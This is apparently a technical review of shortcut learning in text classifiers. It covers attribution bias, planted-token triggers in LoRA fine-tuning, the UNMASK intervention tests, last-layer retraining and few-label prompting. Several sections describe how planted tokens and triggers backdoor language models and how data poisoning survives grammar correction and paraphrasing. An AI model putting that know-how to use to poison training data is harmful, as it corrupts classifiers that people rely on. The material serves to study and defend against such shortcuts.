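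In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a planted trigger makes a model with 8 billion weights answer in French. Some features in its late layers get high attribution scores because they help produce French text, but changing them does not control the response to the trigger.

### What a stop word at the top can prove

Attribution methods rank some token first even if the model has learned nothing. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sequences of 20 meaningless tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, and another contained only "table", "the" and full stops. The models could do no better than guess, so no token or position should have ranked first more often than expected by chance.

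Kamp and colleagues trained each model with ten random seeds and found that the choice of top token was not random for any of the six attribution methods. With ModernBERT, integrated gradients was biased towards full stops over commas, and plain gradients was strongly biased towards the first position in the text. Plain gradients had the largest position bias in most comparisons.

This is consistent with the gradient norm's excellent results on planted tokens. Every text in the planted-token test contains a shortcut that the model uses, so the test measures only whether a method finds a strong signal that is present. A method can do that reliably and still produce a misleading pattern when there is no such signal.

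Well-trained models can also produce such patterns. In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the same models to detect whether a text describes causes and effects, and the models reached F1 scores above 0.98. When LIME was applied to BERT on causal texts, it mostly highlighted causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". On non-causal texts, the attribution methods ranked function words and punctuation among the top tokens more often, since there was no causal word to highlight.

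*GECOBench* (2024), a benchmark in which the relevant words are known, found that gender biases from BERT's pretraining affected its attributions. A word may therefore score highly for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

A stop word's high ranking is stronger evidence that a model relies on it if the word rarely ranks highly in models that don't. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a classifier relies on "the", and that "the" would rank first in 60% of explanations from such a classifier. If "the" also ranks first in 50% of explanations from classifiers that don't rely on it, seeing it ranked first in one explanation raises the probability only to 23%. If it ranks first in 5% of those classifiers' explanations, the probability rises to 75%. The developer needs a comparison model that doesn't rely on "the" to find out which case applies.

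A good comparison model differs from the suspect model only in what it could learn about the feature. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this design for language models with planted triggers. The control model trains on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always paired with normal answers. Both models have seen the trigger, so any difference in how they respond to it must come from the answers paired with it.

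For few-shot text classification, one could do the same with any word that correlates with the labels by chance. If "plot" occurs in four of the training reviews, all of them positive, it would appear in two positive and two negative reviews in the comparison set, with as few other changes as possible. If "plot" ranks equally high in the models trained on the original and comparison sets, its rank is not evidence that the first model learned the correlation.

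Words like "the" need a different comparison because they occur in nearly every review, so moving them between reviews can't balance them across labels. One option is to delete "the" from the training reviews but keep it in the test reviews, so that fine-tuning cannot link it to a label. If "the" still receives the highest attribution score as often, fine-tuning on that word does not explain its ranking.

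Another option is to shuffle the labels, which tests whether the whole list of top tokens reflects anything the model learned from the labels. Five positive labels can be assigned to nine reviews in 126 ways, and many of these will create chance correlations, so the comparison should cover many shuffles and several random seeds.

Chen and colleagues compared their model, fine-tuned on nine reviews, with BERT before fine-tuning. That comparison can show that the explanations changed, but it cannot separate reliance on stop words from the other effects of training on nine reviews and adding a new classification head. Training a few hundred copies of BERT on nine reviews each would take little computing power and would show how often "the" and the full stop rank at the top of the explanations when the labels give the model no reason to use them.

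## One planted token in low-rank fine-tuning of larger models

BERT, the model used in the planted-token tests, is small enough to retrain in full. For models with billions of weights, developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Marcel Mateos Salles and several collaborators found that models fine-tuned this way also follow a planted token. When dates appeared only in training reviews with one label, adding a date to any test review made the model choose that label in at least 98% of cases, rounded to the nearest percent. Mateos Salles's thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (2026), gives these experiments in full and adds new ones on cleaning the data. The evidence on which LoRA settings are riskier is weaker, because the main measure doesn't separate reliance on the token from ordinary mistakes.

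### What the rank controls

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by large grids of weights. Full fine-tuning can change every number in such a grid, *W*. LoRA keeps *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where *r* is the rank. Training changes only *A* and *B*. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights. For a grid that size, LoRA trains 8,192 weights at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64, which is about 3% as many as the full grid has.

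The rank also limits what the correction can do. At rank 1, it measures how strongly a single pattern is present in the input and adds one fixed vector in proportion, while at rank 64 it can respond to 64 patterns. A rank-1 correction that has learned to detect dates might therefore have little room for learning sentiment, though the limit is looser in practice because LoRA usually adds a separate correction to each of many layers.

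### Dates, country names and HTML tags

Mateos Salles used five models with 22 million to 8 billion weights: two from Snowflake's Arctic family, two from Apple's OpenELM family, and Meta's Llama 3 8B. Some results also cover Llama 3.2 3B. The four datasets were IMDB film reviews, financial news with three labels, multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA with five options each, and short biographies sorted into 28 occupations.

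In each experiment, only examples with one chosen label received planted tokens. The planted token was a date, a country name or an HTML tag, placed at the beginning, at the end or in a random position. For example, a financial text might begin "2014-09-25 We are adjusting to the present situation". Each altered text received either one planted token or enough to equal 5% or 10% of its tokens. (A date counts as one token here, although most models split it into several.) The share of examples with the chosen label that were altered ranged from 0% to 100%.

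These tokens mimic artifacts of real data collection. If someone takes positive reviews from a website that stamps each one with a date and negative reviews from a site that doesn't, the presence of a date predicts the label perfectly. In most of the experiments the planted dates varied from review to review, as real ones would, so the models must have learned to react to dates in general.

The clearest result comes from models trained at rank 64 with one date in every review of the chosen label. At test time, all 25,000 reviews contained a date.

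| Training data | Predicted label 0 | Predicted label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in label 0 only | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in label 1 only | 512 | 24,488 |

The test reviews are split evenly between the two labels, so the model in the second row misclassified at least 12,186 of the 12,500 reviews with label 1.

This is an extreme test, because the date removed any need to learn sentiment. If a share *q* of the positive reviews contains a date and no negative review does, the rule "positive if there is a date, otherwise negative" has an accuracy of (1 + *q*)/2, which is 100% in the experiment above. When half of the positive reviews contain a date, the rule is only 75% accurate, and a model must learn something about sentiment to do better. Most of the other results come from this condition, with dates in half of the positive reviews.

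### A measure that hides reliance in accurate models

For those results, Mateos Salles reports the gap between two scores: accuracy on test data with tokens planted as in training, and accuracy on the same data without them. Both are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label. Only one label's examples differ between the two test sets, so the gap has a simple form:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{q}{C}\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

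Here *C* is the number of labels, *a*_with is the accuracy on the texts that contain the token, and *a*_without is the accuracy on the same texts after the token is removed.

When *q* is one half, the gap cannot exceed 25 points on IMDB, 10 on CommonSenseQA or 1.8 on the biographies. Several small models have a gap of 10.04 on CommonSenseQA, which is the maximum, allowing for an odd number of examples. These models must have answered every question with the token correctly and failed every one of them without it. A gap of only 0.9 on the biographies is still half the maximum.

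The gap also depends on how many errors a model makes on clean text, since a token cannot improve an answer that is already right. These are the gaps on IMDB, in percentage points. For LoRA, planted dates made up 10% of each altered text.

| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic 22M | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM 270M | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Arctic 335M | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
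| OpenELM 3B | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.85 | – |

A gap of 0.85 means that the dates raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the altered reviews by 3.4 points. The model may have almost ignored the dates, or it may have relied on them heavily but had little room to improve. If it classified 96.6% of those reviews correctly without the dates, it could gain at most 3.4 points. Putting dates into negative reviews would show which is true, but the only published counts of that kind are in the table of predicted labels, which does not identify the model.

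Other results give better evidence that size does not remove the problem. On CommonSenseQA, where Llama 3 8B makes more mistakes, its gap was about 3 points out of 10, so the planted tokens raised its accuracy on the altered questions by 30 points or more. Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.3 on IMDB after 7,500 training steps. It therefore classified at most 51% of the altered reviews correctly without the dates.

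All these training sets are large, however. The smallest has about 4,550 examples, and planting dates in half of IMDB's positive training reviews alters 6,250 texts. The experiments show what happens when a reliable shortcut is already in the data, but they don't estimate how often such a shortcut appears by accident when someone labels thirty texts, or how strongly a model would follow it after so little training.

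The last column of the table is also evidence against LoRA being the cause. For the two models with 3 billion weights, the gap was several times larger when training changed all the weights than with LoRA at rank 64. Mateos Salles does not state how many dates the full fine-tuning runs used, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that avoiding LoRA would prevent the problem.

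### The effect of rank

Mateos Salles found that a higher rank increases reliance on the planted token when each altered text contains a single planted token, but reduces it when planted tokens make up 10% of the text. The table shows the gaps for the 335-million-parameter Arctic model on IMDB when half of the reviews with one label are altered.

| Rank | One date | One country | One HTML tag | 10% dates | 10% countries | 10% HTML tags |
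|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.21 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 11.54 | 8.25 | 9.91 |
| 16 | 4.07 | 2.07 | 1.79 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 4.72 |
| 32 | 3.82 | 2.91 | 2.45 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 4.54 |
| 64 | 3.62 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.26 |

The gap grows about fourfold from rank 1 to rank 64 with one country name or HTML tag, but shrinks slightly with one date, an exception that Mateos Salles acknowledges. This may be because dates in this format almost never occur in film reviews, while country names and line-break tags occur naturally under both labels. A lone date would then be easy to detect even at rank 1, while a lone country name would be a subtler and less reliable cue. This explanation fits Lovering and colleagues' finding that models prefer features that are easy to extract.

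For the smallest model, accuracy on clean reviews stayed almost flat as the rank rose, while accuracy on reviews with a single planted token went up, which looks like growing reliance on the token. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) provides independent support. It compared ranks from 4 to 512 and found that high-rank models were more vulnerable to planted triggers. Low-rank models were more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to make the model worse in general. Untargeted poisoning differs from heavy planting of one kind of token, so this result does not confirm the second half of the pattern.

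The second half is explained by the models not having finished learning the task at rank 1. With dates at 10% of the text, the smallest model's gap of 20.14 at rank 1 means it classified no more than about 19% of the altered reviews correctly without the dates. It had learned to use the dates but had learned very little about sentiment. Longer training removed most of the difference between ranks.

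| Training steps | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 64 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.14 | 6.97 | 13.17 |
| 5,000 | 6.95 | 4.26 | 2.69 |
| 30,000 | 5.27 | 4.34 | 0.93 |

A smaller gap does not mean that the model relies less on dates, because the gap would also shrink if the model followed dates as strictly as before but made fewer mistakes on reviews without them. *LoRA Users Beware* warns that LoRA setups that use fewer resources are more vulnerable to heavy planting, but this may therefore apply mainly to short training runs.

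To explain the reversal, Mateos Salles proposes that a planted token shifts a text's internal vector in roughly the same direction every time, so one dimension of the LoRA update is enough to exploit it, whereas sentiment needs several. (If so, removing that dimension might remove the shortcut.) Under this theory, when planting is light, relying on the token alone nearly minimises the training loss, so extra dimensions only strengthen the model's reliance on it. When planting is heavy, the token no longer explains all the data, and the model uses the extra dimensions to learn sentiment.

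The first part is plausible, but the second does not fit the experiments. Half the reviews with one label had planted tokens in both conditions, and only the number of tokens per review changed. A rule based on the token alone therefore gets 75% of the training reviews right in both conditions, leaving the other 25% to be classified by sentiment.

### Conditional entropy as a definition

To define a spurious token, Mateos Salles uses conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once one knows that a text contains token *t*:

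$$H(y \mid t) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid t)\,\log_2 p(y \mid t)$$

With two labels, a token that occurs equally often under both has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if 90% of the token's occurrences are under one label, and to 0 if all of them are. A token counts as spurious if its entropy is much lower than that of tokens outside the spurious set. Mateos Salles sets no numerical cut-off, but a planted date stands out in 25,000 reviews. In the unaltered datasets, few or no tokens had low entropy after he removed those found in fewer than 50 texts.

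That filter is essential but impossible to apply to a few-shot training set. A word that occurs in only one of ten reviews always has zero entropy. A word that occurs in two or three reviews also has zero entropy if they all share a label, which happens by chance 44% of the time for two reviews and 17% for three, as calculated earlier. Suppose the ten reviews contain 600 words that occur in one review, 100 that occur in two and 50 that occur in three. About 650 of these words will have zero entropy, including names, numbers and ordinary verbs. A date stamp that appears in three positive reviews would be on the same list, with nothing to distinguish it from the other words.

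The definition still has problems with larger datasets. "Superb" may have low entropy because it expresses a positive opinion, so someone still has to judge which predictive words are irrelevant, as Eisenstein argued about word correlations in general. The definition can also miss words affected by weak collection bias. In the example based on Gardner and colleagues' rejection model, the share of a word's examples labeled positive rose from 50% to 52.6%. The word's entropy would be 0.998 bits, practically the same as a neutral word's, although a significance test can detect the bias in a large enough dataset.

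### Attention entropy as a warning sign

The same formula can measure how evenly a model spreads its attention over a text. If a few tokens receive most of the weight, the entropy is low. Mateos Salles suggests checking a dataset for shortcuts by comparing attention entropy between labels. If one label's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's, the data may contain a spurious feature.

The published evidence is limited to examples from one attention head of the smallest model, and they compare two different reviews. In one comparison at rank 1, the entropy was 6.63 bits for a positive review with a single planted date and 7.58 bits for a negative review without a date. The first value is 87% of the second, well below the threshold.

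But the positive review has about 190 tokens and the negative one about 310. Attention spread evenly over *n* tokens has an entropy of log₂ *n*, or 7.6 and 8.3 bits here. The shorter review's entropy would then be just over 91% of the longer one's, low enough to trigger the warning even if the model paid no special attention to the date. At rank 64, the measured ratio was 92%, which the difference in length could explain entirely.

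The ratio also moved in the wrong direction. Mateos Salles found that the smallest model relied more on a single planted token at higher ranks, yet its attention was less concentrated at rank 64 than at rank 1. A fairer test of the method would use many reviews and compare each one with and without the date. Dividing each entropy by log₂ *n* would at least reduce the effect of length.

### Grammar correction and paraphrasing

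Grammar correction software leaves most stray tokens in training data. Mateos Salles planted names and numbers such as "Houston", "Shakespeare" and "$5" in short film reviews and applied two correction tools. Each tool left between 73% and 95% of the planted tokens, and using both together still left 69% to 87%. Such tools are designed to keep the writer's words, and "Houston" itself is not ungrammatical.

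Paraphrasing with a language model removes some planted tokens more reliably than others. Llama 3 8B kept only 7% of HTML tags and 12% of dates, but 19% of country names, which it could make part of the sentence's meaning. For example, it rewrote "effective but too-tepid biopic Argentina" as a sentence describing a biographical film about Argentina. In a separate test with names and numbers, a version of Mistral 7B kept "Shakespeare" 82% of the time in one dataset.

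From these tests, *LoRA Users Beware* concludes that no existing checker or preprocessor can sanitise a dataset, while *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a companion paper, calls paraphrasing a partial defence against easy cases. In the thesis, paraphrasing the training data cut the success rate of planted tokens at test time from 50.1% to 18.8% for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

Paraphrasing may have worked even better than that, because the remaining 18.8% could consist largely of ordinary mistakes. Mateos Salles defines success as a planted token moving a prediction away from the true label, but the figures look like plain error rates. DistilBERT gets about 20% of these reviews wrong without any planted tokens, and a model that always gives the same answer gets 50% wrong. The success rate also was not clearly related to how many tokens survived. With Llama as the paraphraser,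 it was highest for HTML tags, which survived least often.

Planted tokens that survive paraphrasing can still control a model's predictions. In a further experiment, Mateos Salles planted tokens in 70% of the training reviews, paraphrased the reviews and fine-tuned DistilBERT with LoRA. Adding the opposite label's token then changed between 62% and 85% of the model's predictions. But he chose only cases in which at least 75% of the tokens had survived, so more than half of the training reviews still contained one. The number of surviving tokens needed probably depends on the model and the token. Names planted in about 0.3% of the training data were enough for the GPT-2 model that Eshuijs and colleagues trained.

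## Testing by intervention which surface features a classifier uses

A word can predict a label in the training data without the classifier relying on it, and attribution scores can highlight a word that the classifier ignores. Changing the word and checking whether the prediction changes is a more direct test. *UNMASK* (Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, August 2026) automates this kind of test. It found ten surface patterns tied to labels in MNLI, and edits to the text confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Most of the nine are versions of two known shortcuts, word overlap and negation. Some of the smaller effects could have other causes.

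### Why deleting a word is not enough

Editing the input works well as a test when the feature is irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name. But deleting "not" can change the true label, as Joshi and colleagues noted, and a good classifier should then change its answer too.

One alternative is to keep the feature and change the label, as HANS does with word overlap, but this requires changing other parts of the text. Joshi and colleagues tested BERT on non-entailment pairs with high overlap, and it got 12.9% right on pairs from HANS and 82.5% right on pairs from MNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the low score.

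UNMASK removes a surface feature from an example while keeping its label correct. For instance, a contradiction must still be a contradiction after the negation word is removed. If the classifier then becomes less confident in "contradiction", it was probably relying partly on the word itself.

### From unlabelled pairs to tested rules

UNMASK starts from 5,000 MNLI training pairs, balanced across the three labels. GPT-4o reads them in batches of 40, without the labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. After the system dropped duplicates and patterns with broken code, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.

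One of these rules is true when the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words: "never", "no", "not", "none", "nothing" and 16 contractions such as "don't". The introduction to UNMASK gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" alone, but the detailed results show that this figure is for the whole rule.

The system uses 70% of the pairs to find associations and the other 30% to replicate them. The published percentages for the negation rule imply roughly these counts among the 1,500 replication pairs.

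| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
| No negation word | 342 | 861 |

The odds of contradiction are 1.14 (158/139) with a negation word and 0.40 (342/861) without one, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 could fall below 0.05 by luck alone. To limit such false discoveries, UNMASK uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

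$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05.$$

The first *k* associations pass. On MNLI the largest passing p-value was 0.00399, so at least 42 of the 516 associations passed. Each association also needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and must pass again on the replication pairs. UNMASK then groups rules that tend to be true for the same pairs, ranks them by odds ratio, coverage and precision, and keeps ten.

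### Screening and editing

A surface feature can be associated with a label in the data without the classifier using it. UNMASK first examines examples where a rule that predicts the label from such a feature disagrees with the true label. For instance, "That's not too bad" and "it's better than nothing" form a neutral pair in MNLI, although the hypothesis contains "nothing". A classifier that relies on negation should wrongly answer "contradiction" for such pairs more often than for pairs without a negation word. All ten rules passed this screen for both models. The screen does not show that the rules caused the errors, since pairs with negation may be harder for other reasons.

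For the causal test, GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The rule's own code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The effect of an accepted edit is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x),$$

where *y* is the label associated with the rule. UNMASK confirms a rule if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

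For the negation rule, BERT's probability of "contradiction" fell by an average of 7.9 points over 421 edited pairs (*t* = −5.75).

This figure may understate how much BERT relies on negation in general. In one published edit, the premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style is "unknown". The edited hypothesis no longer meets the rule, because "cannot" is not among the rule's 21 words, but it is still negative. GPT-4o's instructions forbid swapping in synonyms, but this edit passed anyway.

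### What the edits confirmed

The table gives all ten rules, with the average change in BERT's probability for the associated label.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both models |
| Shared words exceed 50% of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both models |
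| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both models |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both models |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both models |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
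| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

Three rules measure word overlap and six involve negation or absolute words. When several patterns occurred in one pair, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, so the effect measured for "and" with "never" may come entirely from "never". Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each figure is an upper limit on what its pattern contributes.

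The result for the last rule does not justify their conclusion that a strong association in the data need not influence the model. The rule's average change of −7.4 points was larger than those of two confirmed rules, and it failed the test because only 27 edited pairs were available. They calculate that a test of that size would detect an effect this large only about a third of the time.

Errors in the edits could also produce some of the smaller effects. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits to inference pairs and found that five had drifted from their original label towards neutral. If one contradiction in ten became neutral, a perfect classifier's probability of "contradiction" could fall by up to 10 points on average. The five cases were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely", so the real fall is probably smaller. On the same edits, RoBERTa's probability barely changed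 for the rule that combines "is" or "are" with "no" (*t* = −0.11), which suggests that drift was not a large problem for at least that rule.

Another possible cause is that the original pairs came from the classifiers' training data. A model may be slightly more confident about a text it has seen than about any rewritten version. Comparing the edits with rewrites that keep the negation word would measure this effect.

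For sentiment, the system confirmed none of the five rules it could test on SST-2 and none of the eight on IMDB. The average changes were −0.26 and −0.67 points. These rules consist of words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which a sound sentiment classifier should use. The result shows that rewriting a text does not always lower a model's confidence. It does not show that BERT ignores "terrible", because the edits kept the sentiment when they removed the words, and a long review usually contains other evidence for it. Nor does it show that sentiment classifiers have no spurious features, because the rules contained only sentiment vocabulary. Both classifiers had trained on full datasets, so the result has little bearing on the BERT trained on nine reviews.

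### Retraining the last layer

UNMASK also uses its rules to reduce a classifier's reliance on the patterns. One method it uses is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. DFR fine-tunes the model as usual, then discards the classification head and freezes the rest. It then trains a new head on a smaller labelled set in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

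In the MNLI training data, 11,158 contradictions but only 1,521 entailments had a negation word in the hypothesis, so a head trained on this data gains accuracy by giving weight to negation. In the balanced set, negation is equally common under every label and doesn't predict the label by itself, so the new head has to use other information in the model's vectors.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In training, every landbird appeared against land and every waterbird against water. On images that paired both kinds of bird with both backgrounds, accuracy was 38.4% for the worst combination. It rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

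Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group a classifier handles worst, is the usual measure for such methods. DFR raised it from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Average accuracy on CivilComments fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. The dataset's 16 groups combine the two labels with mentions of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. People annotated these mentions by hand.

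UNMASK replaced the identity annotations with its own rules, such as checks for religious keywords. With groups defined by these rules, DFR reached 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa. This is comparable to the 70.1% from hand-labelled groups, but not clearly better, because UNMASK's BERT started 3.4 points higher. The method still needs the toxicity labels.

One of the ten CivilComments rules looks for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them, along with any other patterns in the comment, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest change for any rule. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so showing that a classifier uses a feature does not show that the feature is spurious.

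DFR failed when Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to MNLI. BERT's ordinary accuracy fell by 3.4 points, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. UNMASK's largest gain on HANS came from a version of product of experts, which raised accuracy by 12.58 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%. This method trains a small model whose only input is which rules are true of each example, and multiplies that model's label probabilities by the main model's during training. If the small model already predicts "entailment" from word overlap, the main model gains little by learning the same shortcut. For RoBERTa, which started at 74.5%, the gain was 4.1 points.

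DFR may have failed partly because of the data used to retrain the head. Kirichenko and colleagues used held-out examples and found that reusing the training data gave worse results, but UNMASK took its balanced groups from the training data. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the same approach worked on CivilComments.

Equal groups may not suit MNLI either. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. Across their datasets, retraining the head generally helped only when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data. The last layer may also lack useful information. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks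 by training the new classifier on features from all layers.

### What still works with few labels

DFR uses far fewer labels than ordinary training, but still thousands. In the MNLI validation data used by Kirichenko and colleagues, the smallest group is entailment with negation, which has 613 pairs, so six groups of that size contain 3,678 labelled examples.

Statistical discovery also needs many labels. Suppose a word occurs in all five positive reviews of a ten-review set and in none of the five negative ones. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008, the same 0.8% chance calculated earlier for a word in five of ten reviews. This is the lowest p-value possible in a balanced set of ten, but it is twice the largest that passed on MNLI. With 516 tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept the word only if at least 82 tests had p-values that low.

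Replication would also be impossible, because a 30% holdout from ten reviews contains only three, and the lowest p-value that three reviews can give is 1/3.

Even with enough data, these tests would not show which features a few-shot classifier uses. UNMASK tests for associations that recur in new samples, as those caused by collection bias do. A model trained on ten reviews may instead have learned to rely on a word that, by chance, correlates with the label only in those ten. A larger sample would correctly show no association between the word and the label, even though the model relies on the word.

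The editing step can detect such reliance without labels. A developer who suspects the word "plot" could replace it with "story" in unlabelled reviews and measure how the predictions change. The UNMASK results give a rough idea of how many reviews this takes. For the negation rule, the average change and the *t* value imply that the effect had a standard deviation of about 28 points across pairs. With that much variation, about 150 edited texts would give an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 7.9 points at the 0.01 level.

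The screening step needs true labels, but a developer can skip it. UNMASK's check on the edits also uses the known label. For unlabelled text, a person or another model would have to confirm that the edit did not change the meaning relevant to the task.

### Letting attribution choose the edits

Without statistical discovery, a developer could use attribution scores to choose which words to edit, because computing them requires no labels. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) examines this approach. Metamorphic testing compares a model's outputs on related inputs with each other rather than with correct answers. If an edit preserves the meaning of an input, the predicted label should stay the same.

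The experiments used four classifiers fine-tuned on film-review excerpts from SST-2, news articles and GitHub issues. The classifiers were DistilBERT, BART-large and two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one with a classification head and one that generated the label as text. The test texts were 2,000 training texts set aside from each dataset, excluding those that the model being tested misclassified.

Chen and Besenk compared random choice with three attribution methods for selecting words: integrated gradients, attention and occlusion, which masks one word at a time and records the change in the output. Occlusion did best, so they used it in the main comparison. The language model gpt-oss-20b then edited the texts by ablation or injection. Ablation removed the selected word or replaced it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". Injection inserted a distracting word taken from misclassified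 examples. There were also three simpler methods: deleting a word, putting a distracting word at the start, and inserting one at random.

Two automatic checks filtered the edits. The first kept an edit only if an inference model gave a probability above 0.08 both that the original text entailed the edited text and that the edited text entailed the original. The second rejected edits that made the text much less probable under GPT-2, a sign of unnatural wording.

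When the researchers deleted the word that occlusion ranked highest in each SST-2 excerpt, 17.57% of the edits changed DistilBERT's prediction, but only 1.71% both changed it and passed these checks. Deleting "superb" from a short review often removes the sentiment itself, so a changed prediction is not evidence of a fault.

For ablation, choosing words by attribution worked slightly better than choosing them at random. On average, 4.63% of the edits guided by occlusion changed the prediction and passed the checks, compared with 3.91% of the edits to randomly chosen words (*p* = 0.005). Occlusion did better in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. For injection, the rates were 2.76% and 2.67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

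Using a language model to write the edits accounts for most of the advantage Chen and Besenk report for explanation-guided testing, which found 2.30 times as many verified failures as heuristic methods. The two language-model methods averaged a verified failure rate of 3.70% with occlusion, compared with 1.61% for the three simpler methods. With random choice instead of occlusion, the language-model methods still averaged 3.29%, about twice the rate of the simpler ones.

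The small advantage makes sense if many high-scoring words are relevant to the task. Occlusion finds words that affect the output, whether or not they should, and an edit that weakens a relevant word often changes the meaning and fails the checks. Some questionable edits still pass, such as a published example that changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which is no longer clearly positive. Human annotators judged that 94.7% of the edits accepted by the entailment check kept their original label. But verified failures are rare, and the remaining 5.3% may be overrepresented among the edits that change a prediction.

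Individual failures can still be informative. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. The agency's name is irrelevant to whether an article is about business, so the change is good evidence of a spurious feature. Removing the word "bug" from a GitHub issue made BART-large misclassify it even though the remaining text described an error. That word is relevant to the task, but the model gave too little weight to the other evidence.

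## Building and checking a classifier when labels are scarce

A developer with only a few dozen labelled texts can prompt a current large model, which requires no labels, instead of fine-tuning one. Other methods change the training data or procedure to discourage a model from relying on spurious features, but researchers have mostly tested these with a thousand or more labelled examples. With about 20 labels, the best-supported course is to try a prompt first and use the labels to test it.

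| Option | Labelled examples in the main tests | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | none | a clear definition of each label |
| Prompt with examples | 4 to 16, or 5 per label | examples without accidental patterns |
| Training on written explanations | 1,000 | explanations, at least ten of them by people |
| Training on marked words | about 4,000 to 549,000 | marks on the relevant words |
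| Mixing in counterexamples (InterpoLated Learning) | full datasets such as MNLI | counterexamples in the training data |
| Blocking one direction of the update (GRASP) | 3,407 to 7,049 | two LoRA training runs |

### Prompting or fine-tuning

Prompting is much more accurate than fine-tuning when labels are very scarce. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports a comparison on tweets and consumer complaints with five labelled examples per class. Jev, a model designed to make decisions from a prompt, classified 71.3% of new texts correctly without examples and 74.1% with them. MiniLM, a small BERT-style model, classified 53.4% correctly after fine-tuning.

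The strongest alternative to Jev needed about 9 labels per class to match it on a 20-class set of bank customers' questions, or about 180 in total. It needed about 95 per class on the tweets and 500 on the complaints.

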